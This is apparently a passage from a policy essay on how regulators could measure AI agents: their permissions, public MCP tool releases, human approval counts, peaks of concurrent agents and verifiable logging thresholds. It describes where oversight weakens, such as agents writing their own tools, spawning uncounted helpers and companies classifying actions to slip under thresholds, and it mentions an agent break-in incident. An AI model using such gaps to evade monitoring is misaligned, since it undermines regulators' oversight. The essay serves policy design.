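An agent's permissions are the earliest available measure. A company that connects an agent to its payroll knows, before the agent has paid anyone, that it can pay people, whereas user counts are available only after release. Permissions also fit the EU's existing criteria, since Annex XIII already lets the European Commission consider the tools a model has access to. The Commission has sought outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, and these evaluations could show what an agent does with its permissions.

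Public collections of tools can show new abilities even earlier. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. Anyone watching the public tools could have seen this ability coming four to eight months early, without asking either company for data. Stein tried this kind of monitoring on payment tools in a project with the UK's financial authorities.

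Tool monitoring is less informative when agents use general-purpose tools. An inspector who sees that an agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet knows roughly what might go wrong, but permission to use a browser covers reading the news, filing a tax return and emptying a bank account. As agents come to rely on browsers and code runners, inspectors will learn less from a list of their permissions. If agents write their own tools when they need them, inspectors will learn even less, and Stein expects tool monitoring to stop being useful. Coding agents had already helped create 62% of new MCP servers by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

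A count of human approvals may also be a poor measure of an agent's safety, because someone who approves hundreds of steps a day is probably not reading very carefully by the end. Anthropic advises against requiring approval of every action and would ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit from a lighter rule. In its data, though, experienced users approved fewer steps and interrupted more, which gives the advice some support.

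#### Agents running at once

Some harms depend on how many agents are running at once. Stein mentions that agents could flood government websites or emergency phone lines, or that many financial agents could start a bank run by withdrawing money at the same time. These harms remain mostly theoretical.

The average number of agents acting at once would mislead here. Suppose each of the 100,000 agents in the worked example takes five seconds over each of its 400 daily actions. Each is then active for 2,000 seconds a day, so about 2,300 are acting at a typical moment. If a rumour about a bank sets them all off at 9 a.m., 100,000 act at once. A regulator interested in bank runs would need to know that peak, ideally in advance.

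It would also need a definition of one agent. Some agents split a job among temporary helpers and combine the results. A company could count an agent with ten helpers as one agent or eleven, and its cloud host might see only that a server is busy. Of the three units, this one is the least ready for use in a legal threshold.

### The case for a crude number

A measure that everyone can verify may be more useful than a better one that nobody can check. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point. They don't object to proxies as such, since the law uses them all the time, and they think lawmakers without technical training will find it easier to follow changes in companies than changes in models. Courts know how to read the accounting rules that decide a dispute over gross revenue. If the dispute were instead over whether 0.8% or 1.6% of an agent's actions were irreversible, the answer would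 depend on the output of a classifier, probably one built by the company under investigation.

If a number is hard to check, companies can also decide for themselves that a law doesn't apply to them. If the threshold were 100,000 irreversible actions a day, the agent service could count emails as reversible because the sender can follow up with an apology. It might then report 90,000, and a regulator without access to its logs couldn't prove otherwise.

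The main defence of crude measures like user counts and revenue is that they are easy to verify. This defence works much better for revenue than for the EU's user count, which outsiders can't easily check.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that agent data can become easier to check. Anthropic had the transcripts of its fourth break-in for months but found them only when it was preparing to show records to an outsider. A law could require developers to log their agents' actions in a common format and let an independent examiner draw the sample and choose the classifier. The examiner could use a sample instead of an exact total, since a million calls would be enough to estimate a share of around 1% closely. Using the same classifier for every company would at least make their results comparable.

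Such a law would still have to specify who must keep the logs. A revenue threshold would be an easy way to do that, but it would exempt the service with 400,000 irreversible actions a day, because its revenue, at $360 a year for each agent, would be too low.
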